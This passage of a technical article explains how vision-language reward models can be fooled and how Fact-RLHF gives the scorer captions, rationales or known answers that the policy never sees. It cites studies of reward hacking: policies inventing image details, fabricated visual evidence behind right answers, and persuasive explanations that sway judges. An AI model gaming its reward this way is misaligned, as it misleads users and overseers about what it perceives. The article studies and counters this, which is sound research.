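# Reward models for vision-language training that see captions, answers or detected objects

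## Why a reward model can be fooled about an image

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. It may name the objects in a photograph, read a sign or explain a chart. Developers often finish its training with reinforcement learning, in which a second model, called the reward model, scores its answers and training adjusts the first model to raise those scores. This depends on the reward model telling true statements about the image from false ones, which it often cannot do if it processes the picture through the same kind of vision network as the model in training. One remedy is to give the reward model written facts about the image, such as human captions, known answers or a list of the objects present, while the model in training gets only the image and the question.

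### From example answers to reinforcement learning

LLaVA, an open vision-language model from 2023, has a typical design. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of numerical features. A linear layer converts those features into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the question. Its text about a picture therefore depends partly on the image features and partly on what it learned from its training data about what such pictures usually contain.

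Training on images starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's roughly 150,000 example dialogues from captions and the positions of labelled objects, without seeing the images. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, point out that some of these dialogues do not match their pictures. They also see a problem with fine-tuning itself, because whoever writes the example answers does not know what the model can make out in the image. When an example names a small object that the vision encoder misses, fine-tuning teaches the model to name things it has no evidence for.

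Developers then collect preference data. For an image $I$ and a prompt $x$, an annotator compares two answers and marks one of them, $y^+$, as better than the other, $y^-$. The reward model $r_\theta$ learns from these pairs by minimising the pairwise loss, also known as the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(I,x,y^+) - r_\theta(I,x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

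Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other answer's. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for the same prompt doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the difference. A score of 2.3 therefore only ranks an answer against other answers to the same question, and doesn't estimate whether the answer is true.

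Some researchers use the term "reward model" more broadly. Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, also includes fixed rules and language models that write out their verdicts. A vision-language model that writes out its verdicts is usually called a judge, and much of the recent evidence is about judges.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model in training is the policy, $\pi$. It writes answers to new prompts, and training maximises their expected score minus a penalty:

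$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(I,x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y \mid I,x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty can limit the damage from wrong scores, but it doesn't correct them.

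Most of this training uses one of two algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO makes answers more probable when they score better than expected and less probable when they score worse, and it clips each update to keep changes to the policy small. It needs an extra network, the value model, to estimate the expected score. GRPO does not use a value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in the group contains the same invented detail, subtracting the mean removes any penalty they share for it, so the policy does not learn to avoid it.

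### Hallucination and reward hacking

A hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. Sun and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a motorcycle with nobody on it. Asked the gender of the person riding it, LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with better fine-tuning data answered that the rider was a man. The question presupposes a rider, and most pictures that prompt such a question would contain one, so both answers fit the expectation but contradict the image. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect such errors, lists miscounting, wrong relations between things and misread text as hallucinations, along with invented people and objects.

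Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines it using the true objective $r^\star$, which nobody can compute, and the proxy reward $\tilde r$ that training uses instead. Hacking occurs when optimisation moves the policy towards answers with a high $\tilde r$ and a falling $r^\star$. Suppose the reward model does not detect that the motorcycle has no rider, and annotators have tended to prefer fuller answers. "A man in a dark jacket and a helmet" may then outscore "a man", and a policy that learns to add the jacket raises its score while making its answer worse.

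A reward model can be fooled even when the final answer is right. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the policy answers a question about a chart correctly and earns a high reward, but supports the answer with visual evidence that it made up.

### Why the reward model misses what the policy invents

A common way to build a reward model is to copy the fine-tuned model, replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number, and train the result on preference pairs. This saves a lot of work because the copy can already process images, but the copy also inherits the original's vision encoder and any errors the original learned in matching words to images. In Sun and colleagues' first experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations, and they attributed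 this to the inheritance.

A small idealised calculation shows what such a reward model learns. Take a set of images that the shared features cannot tell apart, and a detail, say a helmet on the motorcycle's seat, that is present in a fraction $p$ = 80% of them. Annotators see the real images. They prefer the answer that mentions the helmet when it is there and the answer that omits it when it is not. The reward model has the same features in every case, so it has to give the helmet the same bonus $\Delta$ in every case, and the pairwise loss is lowest at

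$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39$$

The bonus for mentioning a helmet is positive, and it is the same for images with no helmet. Although the annotators made no mistakes and the training worked perfectly, the reward model has learned how likely a helmet is rather than whether the image shows one.

Reinforcement learning amplifies this. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the odds of mentioning the helmet by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ that factor is 16, so a policy that mentioned the helmet in half of its answers before training mentions it in 94% afterwards. Answers with an invented helmet rise from 10% to 19% of the total, while the average score also rises. The annotators would on balance prefer the new policy, because the helmet usually is there. A pairwise label records which answer won but not by how much, so an annotator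 cannot mark an invented helmet as a worse fault than an omitted one.

The argument above simplifies how real reward models miss visual information, so it needs experimental support. Experiments on text models give good support to the claim that reward models inherit errors from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned five reward models from each. They then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and had the others score its pick. Reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated it, while those from other runs scored it markedly lower. The gap persisted in larger models, up to 3 billion parameters. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), language-model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the analysis controlled for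 accuracy. These results make it likely that a reward model will share the errors of a policy that has the same pretraining, but neither study involved images, so they don't show how large the effect is for vision.

Reward models may make little use of images. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three image-based preference datasets and then removed the images at test time. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset fell by only 2.8 percentage points on average, so the wording of the two answers was nearly enough to pick the preferred one. With images in place, average accuracy was 91.4% on pairs from the same dataset but 68.1% on pairs from the other datasets, where the verbal cues worked less well. During reinforcement learning, the policy's outputs drift away from the text the reward model was trained on, so the lower figure is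 probably the better guide to the reward model's accuracy at that stage.

A scorer also can't rely on invented details looking invented, because a model can evidently write a convincing answer from what it expects an image to show. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The team also fine-tuned a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on the held-out test without access to any X-rays. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

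Failing to see what is in an image explains only some of the errors. *VL-RewardBench* (2024), an early test of vision-language judges, found that they failed mostly at basic perception. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated perception from judgment more carefully in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took correct answers, changed a visual attribute such as a colour or a count, left the reasoning intact, and had judges compare the two versions. They also asked each judge directly about the visual fact. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, got 30.5% of the comparisons wrong. In 14.0% of all comparisons, it also failed the direct question. In another 16.4%, it answered the direct question correctly but still did not rank the true answer above the false one.

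In about half of these errors, the judge could extract the relevant fact from the image but did not apply it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that judges often favour the more informative answer even when they can recognise that it conflicts with the image.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much text alone can change a judge's verdict. They held the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the explanation that came with the answer. Across 14 judges that had no reference answer, adding an ordinary justification cut the rejection rate for wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7%. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect. The rejection rate for correct answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%, so the judges became more lenient,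 with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was included, although explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of images.

During training, a policy can therefore increase its reward by writing more plausible text around an answer that is still false. A better vision encoder would address cases where the reward model misperceives the image, but it would help less when the model has the visual information and relies on the text anyway. Giving the reward model written facts about the image may help in both cases, because they put the contradiction into words, which these models weigh heavily.

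### Facts for the scorer alone

Privileged context is information about the image that the scorer receives during training and the policy never does. It comes in several kinds. Captions describe the whole picture, and some datasets have several human-written captions per image. Rationales are short written explanations of why the answer to a particular question is right. Dataset answers are the known answers, such as "yes" or "B", to questions with a fixed set of options. Annotated objects are labels that people attached to the things in a picture, and detector outputs are labels generated by machine for pictures that nobody labelled.

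Fact-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues used to train LLaVA-RLHF, gives the reward model captions or rationales. *ContextRL* (2026) provides a full worked solution, where earlier methods provided only the final answer, so the reward model can also catch correct answers reached through false steps.

In the helmet calculation, a caption that reliably mentions the helmet splits the look-alike images into two groups. The reward model can then reward the detail in one group and penalize it in the other, which it could not do from the image features alone.

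The policy isn't given the captions, answers or detected objects that the reward model sees, because users will supply only an image and a question. If it had captions during training, it could earn high scores by paraphrasing them without learning much from the image. The reward model is used only during training, so it can use any information available then. *ContextRL* relaxes this separation somewhat. During training, its reward model, which has access to the solution, writes a report on the policy's mistakes, and the policy uses the report to make a second attempt.

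Better scores do not improve the policy's vision, however. Consistent scoring can teach the policy to use its image features if they reveal the helmet, but otherwise the policy is still guessing. Suppose a true mention adds $a$ to the reward and a false one subtracts $b$. If the helmet is present with probability $p$, mentioning it raises the average reward whenever $pa > (1-p)b$. At $p = 0.8$, the penalty for a false mention must be more than four times the reward for a true one before leaving the helmet out becomes the better choice. With equal weights, even a perfectly informed reward model would train this policy to guess that the helmet is there.

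## The reward model that reads captions in LLaVA-RLHF

The practice of giving the reward model facts that the policy never gets goes back to Fact-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues released in September 2023. They used it to train LLaVA-RLHF, which they believed was the first vision-language model successfully trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Developers of text models had dealt with weak reward models by collecting new human comparisons as the policy changed. Sun and colleagues considered this expensive and thought it might not help a reward model that had trouble matching words to images. They instead used descriptions that people had already written. COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs, has five captions for each picture, and A-OKVQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about pictures, has short rationales for its answers.

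### The added line in the scoring prompt

A reward model of this type takes one sequence of image features and text as input. The paper gives two templates for that sequence, which differ in one line.

| Position | Plain reward model | Fact-RLHF reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image | Image |
| 2 | (no line) | "Factual Information": five COCO captions or three A-OKVQA rationales |
| 3 | User's question | User's question |
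| 4 | Policy's answer | Policy's answer |
| 5 | Score | Score |

For general questions about COCO pictures, the reward model receives the five captions joined into one passage. For A-OKVQA questions, it receives the rationales. The captions are the same whatever the user asks, while a rationale often nearly states the answer to its question.

If $f$ stands for the facts, the reward $r_\theta(I,x,y)$ becomes $r_\theta(I,f,x,y)$, while the policy remains $\pi(y \mid I,x)$. The reward model takes an extra input but needs no change to its architecture.

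The new line with the captions comes before the answer. This order matters because, in a language model like LLaVA's, each token's representation can draw only on the tokens before it. The model can therefore relate each word of the answer to the captions as it processes that word. If the captions came after the answer, only the last few positions could combine the two.

The template includes no instruction to check the answer against the facts and no rule for judging claims that the facts neither confirm nor contradict. The reward model has to learn both from examples.

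### The restaurant sign

The paper illustrates the method with a photograph of a restaurant sign, captioned "Javier's Tacos – Mexican Fast Food – Open 24 hours". When asked what the image contains, the policy can't make out the sign clearly and answers "American Fast Food". The reward model, which has the caption, gives this answer a score of 0.0.

A plain reward model working from equally blurred features would have to score the guess by how likely it is, and American fast food is a likely guess for a fast-food sign. With the caption, the reward model can compare two phrases instead. It has to match "American" in the answer with "Mexican" in the caption, recognize that both describe the same restaurant's food, and detect that they conflict. A language model can do this from the text alone. PPO then makes the answer less probable.

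The score in the illustration is low only if other answers to the same question score higher, and the illustration shows no other answers. It is also a schematic, so the score may not come from a real run.

The example is also easy because its caption practically transcribes the sign, whereas COCO captions more often describe a scene in a sentence. "A restaurant with a lit sign at night" would have been a good caption too, but it would have given the reward model no evidence against the policy's guess.

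A low score doesn't supply the right answer, either. The policy can learn to answer "Mexican" only if it sometimes produces that word and gets a higher reward for it. If the image features don't distinguish one cuisine from another, the policy can raise its score more reliably with a vaguer answer that the caption supports, such as "a fast-food restaurant".

### Training on 10,000 comparisons

The reward model has LLaVA's architecture, with CLIP as the vision encoder and Vicuna as the language model. Its scoring layer turns the representation of the last token, $h_{\text{last}}$, into a single number:

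$$r_\theta(I,f,x,y) = w^\top h_{\text{last}}$$

The last token is the natural place to read a score, because its representation can include information from the image, the facts, the question and the whole answer.

The reward model starts as the 13-billion-parameter (13B) version of LLaVA-SFT+, the team's fine-tuned LLaVA, and scores both a 7B policy and a 13B policy. Even without captions, it has a considerable advantage over the 7B policy because its language model is larger and it takes images at 336 by 336 pixels, against 256 by 256 for the policy. The 13B policy starts from the same LLaVA-SFT+ model and takes images at the same resolution, so the reward model's only advantages over it are the facts it is given and what it learned from human comparisons. Captions are most needed to expose errors that both models inherit from LLaVA-SFT+.

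Sun and colleagues built the reward model by training only a LoRA module on top of LLaVA-SFT+, according to their project page. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. Most of the reward model therefore stays as supervised fine-tuning left it, and preference training was not meant to improve its visual perception.

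The comparisons come from LLaVA conversations that the team had kept out of fine-tuning. For each conversation, a fine-tuned model wrote two new versions of the last answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then chose the version with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two tied.

The plain reward model and the augmented one learn from the same labels. With facts, the loss is

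$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(I,f,x,y^+) - r_\theta(I,f,x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

The two scores being subtracted use the same facts. If the score were a sum $g(I,f,x) + h(I,x,y)$, with only the first term depending on the facts, that term would cancel and the captions would have no effect on the loss. Captions can lower the loss only by changing how the two answers compare, so the reward model has to learn how the facts relate to the answer. Recognizing a caption's general topic does not lower the loss by itself.

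Sun and colleagues supply the facts both when they train the reward model and when it scores the policy. If the facts appeared only at scoring time, the model would not have learned how to use them. The rationales may have this problem. All 10,000 comparisons come from LLaVA conversations, so the facts in the reward model's training were presumably all captions. Rationales would then have first appeared during reinforcement learning, with no human labels from which the model could learn how they bear on an answer.

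LLaVA's conversations also suit the method unusually well. GPT-4 wrote them from captions and object positions, so many of the questions are probably about things the captions mention. Questions from real users aren't based on captions, so a reward model trained this way might benefit less from the facts when it scores answers to them.

The labels are noisy, as the workers who made them agreed with one another 69% of the time on a held-out set. The team hired 28 workers, each of whom had passed a five-question test. They made roughly 15,000 annotations in all, or about 540 each on average, but the most active worker made 4,006, more than a quarter of the total. The comparisons cost $3,000 according to the paper's main text, or $5,000 including trials according to its appendix.

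The instructions contain an error in a worked example about a cat on a couch. The first answer says the cat's front paws are under its chest, and the explanation calls this a hallucination because the paws are in front of the chest. Yet the verdict above the explanation names the first answer as the one with fewer hallucinations.

A single score also may not preserve the workers' priorities, which were to judge honesty first and use helpfulness only to break ties. A scalar reward preserves that order only if the penalty for a hallucination exceeds any possible gain from helpfulness, and the pairwise loss doesn't guarantee this. Sun and colleagues considered a separate reward model for honesty that would take priority over the general one, but they left it for future work.

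### When the caption contradicts and when it is silent

Captions are short, and most true statements about a photograph appear in none of them. The reward model therefore has to treat a claim that the facts contradict differently from one that they leave open. Some made-up answers about the restaurant sign show the range of cases:

| Answer | Relation to the caption | What good scoring requires |
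|---|---|---|
| "A Mexican fast-food place" | The caption supports it | A high score |
| "A fast-food place" | The caption supports it, with less detail | A fairly high score |
| "An American fast-food place" | The caption contradicts it | A low score |
| "A fast-food place with a red awning" | The caption is silent about the awning | A decision based on the image |

The training data doesn't label these relations. It labels only which answer in each pair won, and often the captions have no bearing on why. For example, a comparison can depend on the position of a cat's paws, which captions usually omit. The reward model can learn only one thing about using captions from such pairs, which is that they don't always help.

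Silence is still evidence, and an extension of the helmet calculation shows how much it should count. Suppose again that a helmet is present in a fraction $p$ = 80% of images that look alike to the model. Captions mention a helmet that is there with probability $m$ and never mention one that isn't. Among the images whose captions say nothing of a helmet, the pairwise loss is lowest when the bonus for mentioning it is

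$$\Delta_{\text{silent}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log(1-m)$$

If captions mention half of all helmets, the bonus falls from 1.39 to 0.69, but the reward model still favours the guess. The bonus is zero at $m$ = 75% and about −0.92 at 90%, where the reward model treats a helmet missing from the captions as probably made up.

The right response to silence thus depends on what the claim is about. People who caption a photograph of an elephant almost always mention the elephant, so captions with no elephant in them count heavily against an answer that has one. They rarely mention a doorknob, and its absence from the captions means next to nothing. A reward model has to learn something like a separate $m$ for each kind of object and attribute, and 10,000 noisy comparisons are not many to learn it from. Its language model does bring some knowledge of what people tend to mention, which probably helps.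 (Where captions omit too much, true details can lose reward, a problem that later methods try to solve.)

Sun and colleagues handled the same problem differently when they built MMHal-Bench, a 96-question test of hallucination. Its judge is a text-only version of GPT-4, which gets a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer in place of the picture. The judge's prompt contains five worked examples, followed by a warning that the human answer may be incomplete and an instruction to be cautious. In one example, a model's answer fails to name Houston as the location but is rated as having no hallucination, because leaving something out is not a false claim.

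Another of these examples shows how hard it is to separate hallucinations from acceptable added details. The human answer describes a dog lying under a yellow umbrella on a beach, and the model's answer calls the dog brown and places it near the water. The example labels the model's answer a hallucination because there is no water in the image. But the human answer mentions neither water nor the dog's colour. Whoever wrote the example had presumably looked at the photograph. A judge without the photograph can learn from the example only that an unmentioned colour is acceptable and unmentioned water is not.

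GPT-4 has these written rules, while the reward model has only the added line and the labels. The reward model does receive the image, so in principle it can check claims that the captions don't cover. For those claims, however, it relies on the same vision that made the plain reward model unreliable.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The team trained the final reward model for one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Its choices matched the human labels in 65% of 500 validation pairs, which the team describes as near the 69% agreement among workers. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so the two figures are hard to tell apart.

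That doesn't put the reward model near the limit of what is possible. Suppose that each pair has one truly better answer and that every worker finds it with the same probability $q$, independently of the others. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.69 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.81$$

A perfect reward model would then match a single worker's label 81% of the time. One that matches 65% of the labels would choose the truly better answer in about 74% of pairs. These assumptions are crude, since some pairs have no better answer and workers surely share some mistakes. But they suggest that, on the kind of answers it trained on, the reward model is a little less accurate than one paid annotator and picks the worse answer about a quarter of the time.

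The paper gives no accuracy for the plain reward model, so we can't tell from the 65% whether the captions improved the reward model's choices, or by how much. The plain model might have reached 55%, which would mean the captions helped a lot, or 64%, which would mean they barely helped on these pairs. Evidence that the added facts help has to come from comparing the policies trained with and without them.

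High accuracy with captions wouldn't prove that the model uses them, since reward models can do well on held-out pairs from the wording of the answers alone. A direct test would score the same pairs with the right captions and then with captions from another picture. If accuracy barely changed, the captions would be contributing little. Sun and colleagues report no such test, but they released most of what it requires. Their project page lists the file of 10,000 comparisons, and the account zhiqings posted LoRA modules for the reward model and the policy in *LLaVA-RLHF-13b-v1.5-336* on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Swapping the captions would show how much the released model depends on them. Measuring how much they improve a reward model would also require training one without them.

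### Reinforcement learning with the informed score

The policy trains on about 72,000 prompts: 50,000 from LLaVA conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, and 10,000 yes-or-no questions from VQA-v2, another dataset of questions about pictures. The team took only the first question from each conversation because a later question would have to include GPT-4's earlier answers, which sometimes contained hallucinations. This creates a mismatch, because the reward model learned from the last answer in each conversation but now scores the first.

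At each step, the reward model scores the policy's answers using the images, questions, and captions or rationales, and PPO updates the policy with those scores. The value model starts as a copy of the reward model, so it has 13B parameters even when the policy has 7B.

The main settings were these:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Answers per PPO step | 512, in two sets of 256 |
| Length of training | 4 passes through the prompts, about 500 steps |
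| Peak learning rate | 0.00003, with cosine decay |
| Weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$ | 0.1, held constant |
| Discount and smoothing parameters ($\gamma$, $\lambda$) | 1 and 1 |
| Rank of the LoRA matrices | 64 |

Four models have to be in memory at once: the policy, the reward model, the value model and the original policy, which is used to compute the KL penalty. LoRA makes this feasible by keeping the number of trainable weights small. The LLaVA-RLHF code repository lists the hardware as eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

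A KL weight of 0.1 restrains the policy only loosely. In the helmet example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the factor on the odds of mentioning the helmet from 16 to $4^{10}$, or about a million. Five hundred steps of PPO wouldn't bring the policy anywhere near that point. Still, the penalty would do little to stop a policy that had found a false detail the reward model scored highly, so the score itself has to provide most of the protection.

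The settings for $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ determine how the score reaches individual words. With both at 1, the signal for the token at position $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = R_t - V_t$$

where $R_t$ is all the reward from that token to the end of the answer and $V_t$ is the value model's prediction at that point. The reward model gives its score once, for the complete answer, so the same score enters $R_t$ for every token. When "American fast food" gets a low score, the two accurate words share the blame with the false one. Only the value model's predictions, and the repetition of similar cases over many answers, can separate them.

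The same problem affects the human labels, which rank whole answers. *RLHF-V* (2024) argues that such rankings make it hard to assign credit to the right part of an answer, and that crediting the wrong features often leads to reward hacking. It had annotators correct the hallucinated segments directly. Fact-RLHF still labels and scores whole answers. A caption can help the reward model detect that an answer contains an error, but the score passed to the policy doesn't indicate which words were wrong.

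For PPO, Sun and colleagues add terms computed by fixed rules to the learned score. These terms depend on the answer's length and, where a dataset supplies the correct answer, on whether the policy gave it.

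## Known answers and rule-based terms in the reward

Sun and colleagues list the values of their rule-based terms in an appendix:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Correctness, for questions with a known answer | 2 for the right choice, 0 for a wrong or irrelevant response |
| Incompleteness | −8 for an unfinished response |
| Length, general questions | (tokens ÷ 896) × −10 |
| Length, detailed descriptions | (tokens ÷ 896) × −40 |
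| Length, complex reasoning | (tokens ÷ 896) × +2.5 |

The divisor, 896, is the maximum response length in tokens. A 224-token response is a quarter of that length, so its length term is −2.5 for a general question, −10 for a detailed description and +0.625 for a complex reasoning question.

### Correctness and length in Fact-RLHF

The correctness term applies only to the A-OKVQA and VQA-v2 questions, and it is large compared with the learned score. Under the pairwise loss, a score lead of 2 means annotators would prefer the higher-scored answer about 88% of the time, so the reward model has to score a wrong choice well above the correct one to cancel the term.

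A wrong answer and an irrelevant one both earn 0. "I can't tell" presumably counts as irrelevant. If so, the term gives the policy no reason to admit uncertainty, since a blind guess on a yes-or-no question earns 1 on average.

Sun and colleagues penalize length because models trained on human feedback often become wordier. Users and automated judges may like the longer answers, but in vision-language models the extra text tends to bring more hallucinations. In a detailed description, the length term subtracts about 0.89 from the reward for a 20-token sentence. Adding the sentence raises the total reward only if the learned score rises by more than that, which means the reward model has to predict that more than about 71% of annotators would prefer the longer version. For the same sentence, the length term subtracts 0.22 in a general answer and adds 0.06 in a complex reasoning answer.

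The paper doesn't explain why the sign flips, but the question types suggest a reason. A detailed description lists many small details, and the image has to support each one. A typical complex question asks what a beginner skier should watch out for in the pictured conditions. A good answer is mostly general knowledge, so a longer explanation is less likely to misdescribe the picture. The incompleteness term limits the bonus. If "incomplete" means cut off at 896 tokens, an overlong answer to a complex question gets 2.5 − 8 = −5.5.

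The bonus may also have raised the model's test scores. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the answers, reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's score by 14.5 points on complex questions, compared with 4.2 on conversation and 4.4 on detailed description. Some of that difference could come from GPT-4 giving longer answers higher ratings.

The length term applies the same penalty whether a sentence is true or false. It pushes the policy to drop the sentences that add least to the learned score, which are the false ones only if the reward model can identify them.

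### Right answers from wrong descriptions

In 2025 many developers dropped the learned reward model for questions with checkable answers and trained vision-language models on the answers alone. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, give the usual formula:

$$r = \alpha\, r_f + \beta\, r_a$$

The format reward $r_f$ checks that the response has its reasoning and answer in the right places, and the accuracy reward $r_a$ checks the answer against the dataset. Most of this work uses GRPO.

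Checking a response against an exact answer rules out one kind of reward hacking, in which a persuasive explanation sways a judge into rewarding a wrong answer. But a program that compares only the letters of multiple-choice answers ignores the reasoning before them. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B bases its solution to a geometry problem on a right triangle that isn't in the diagram and still reaches the correct answer. Answer-only training rewards that response as much as one with sound reasoning.

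Models often answer correctly despite misperceiving the image. *Do You See Me* (2025) found visual perception errors in 29.0% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's correct answers to a set of visual reasoning questions, and only 54.8% of its correct answers were free of every kind of error. Models can also describe an image faithfully and then answer wrongly, as *Journey Before Destination* (2025) shows. Accuracy on final answers is therefore a poor measure of how often a model hallucinates before it answers.

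Xiao and colleagues studied how answer-only training affects these errors. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems, and annotators then checked its reasoning on 50 problems from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. The counts below come from the paper, and the percentages in the last two rows are calculated from them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
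| Right answers | 30 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Correct perception | 22 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Wrong perception among right answers | 11 of 30 (37%) | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Right answers when perception was correct | 19 of 22 (86%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Right answers when perception was wrong | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |

An answer-only reward favours accurate perception only to the extent that accurate perception makes a right answer more likely. Before training, the model was 47 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when it had read the diagram correctly than when it had misread it. After training, the gap was 38 points. The model had become better at reaching the right answer from a wrong reading, so the reward favoured correct readings less.

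In the older Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of right answers with wrong perception fell slightly, from 4 of 19 (21%) to 5 of 28 (18%). Xiao and colleagues found no statistically significant change in perception for either model (p = 0.69 for the newer and 0.22 for the older), but a test on 50 problems could easily miss a modest improvement.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical models, reports that in 38–43% of responses the model made claims about the image but gave the same answer whatever the image contained. Models trained by reinforcement learning made visual claims more often than the baseline. In the responses with unchanged answers, the answer didn't depend on the image, but the claims about it could still have been true.

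### Answer-only training without the right images

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, tested how much answer-only training depends on images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models with GRPO on Geometry3K, which has about 2,100 training problems, and then repeated the training on three damaged versions of the data. The first replaced the diagrams with blank images, the second paired each problem with a random image from the dataset, and the third kept the diagrams but removed the conditions and questions from the text. The reward still compared each response with the original answer.

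They then tested every model on four benchmarks of visual mathematics with the images and text intact. The average scores were:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Normal data | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random images | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| Text removed | 42.34 | 53.51 |

Training on blank images gave the 3B model half the improvement it got from normal data, and gave the 7B model 86% of it. Random images produced the best 7B model. Its lead of 0.7 points is too small to suggest that random images are better than the correct ones, but the correct ones evidently weren't contributing much.

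A model can learn from blank images because it sometimes answers correctly without seeing the diagram. The 7B model started with 9.7% accuracy on Geometry3K with the diagrams blanked out. Each correct response earned the full reward, and GRPO made the whole response more likely, both the invented diagram and any sound algebra that followed. Zhang and colleagues think the algebra is what carries over, because blank-image training gave no clear advantage over normal training on blank-image tests.

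The trained models do use images at test time. With blank images, the normally trained 7B model's average fell from 53.52 to 30.68. But the experiment casts doubt on whether the training improved their use of images, and the results by question type add to that doubt. On MathVerse, which sorts problems by how much of the information is in the text, normal training raised the 7B model's accuracy by 5.0 points on the most text-heavy problems and by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the other types.

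These results come from mathematics, where much of the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also trained on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about rendered scenes of simple shapes, and blank images again worked about as well as real ones. But they tested those models on the same mathematics benchmarks, which would barely reflect any improvement in scene perception. Real images also accounted for half of the 3B model's improvement. Together, the results suggest that a true answer known only to the scorer can raise accuracy substantially while giving the policy little incentive to describe the image correctly.

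### Testing a caption by answering from it

Several methods reward the description itself. In the simplest version, the policy writes a caption before it reasons, and a language model without access to the image answers the question from the caption. The policy earns a reward for the caption if that answer is correct.

Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, adopted this scheme after plain GRPO had taught their model to write short, empty reasoning that was good enough for easy questions and failed on hard ones. Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Ground What You See*, use a similar caption reward specifically against hallucination. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, train a model only to write captions and test each caption with questions the policy hasn't seen. Xiao and colleagues' Perception-R1 instead compares the policy's reasoning with a list of visual facts.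 The four methods use different ground truth:

| Method | What does the checking | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Visionary-R1, by Xia and colleagues | The policy's own language model, answering from the caption | The dataset answer |
| Caption reward of Pan and colleagues | A separate language model, answering from the caption | The dataset answer |
| CapRL, by Xing and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model, answering from the caption | Answers written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
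| Perception-R1, by Xiao and colleagues | A text-only language model, comparing the response with a list | The dataset answer, plus facts extracted from Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions |

Unlike Fact-RLHF, none of them uses human captions.

Pan and colleagues' results show why answer-only training needs some addition. Plain GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MathVista from 63.7 to 69.3, but lowered it on two hallucination benchmarks: from 84.4 to 83.6 on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in an image, and from 46.5 to 42.3 on VideoHallucer, which covers video. Their full method has the policy write a plan, a caption, its reasoning and an answer, in that order. They removed parts of it to measure the effect of each (MMVU is a test of expert-level video understanding):

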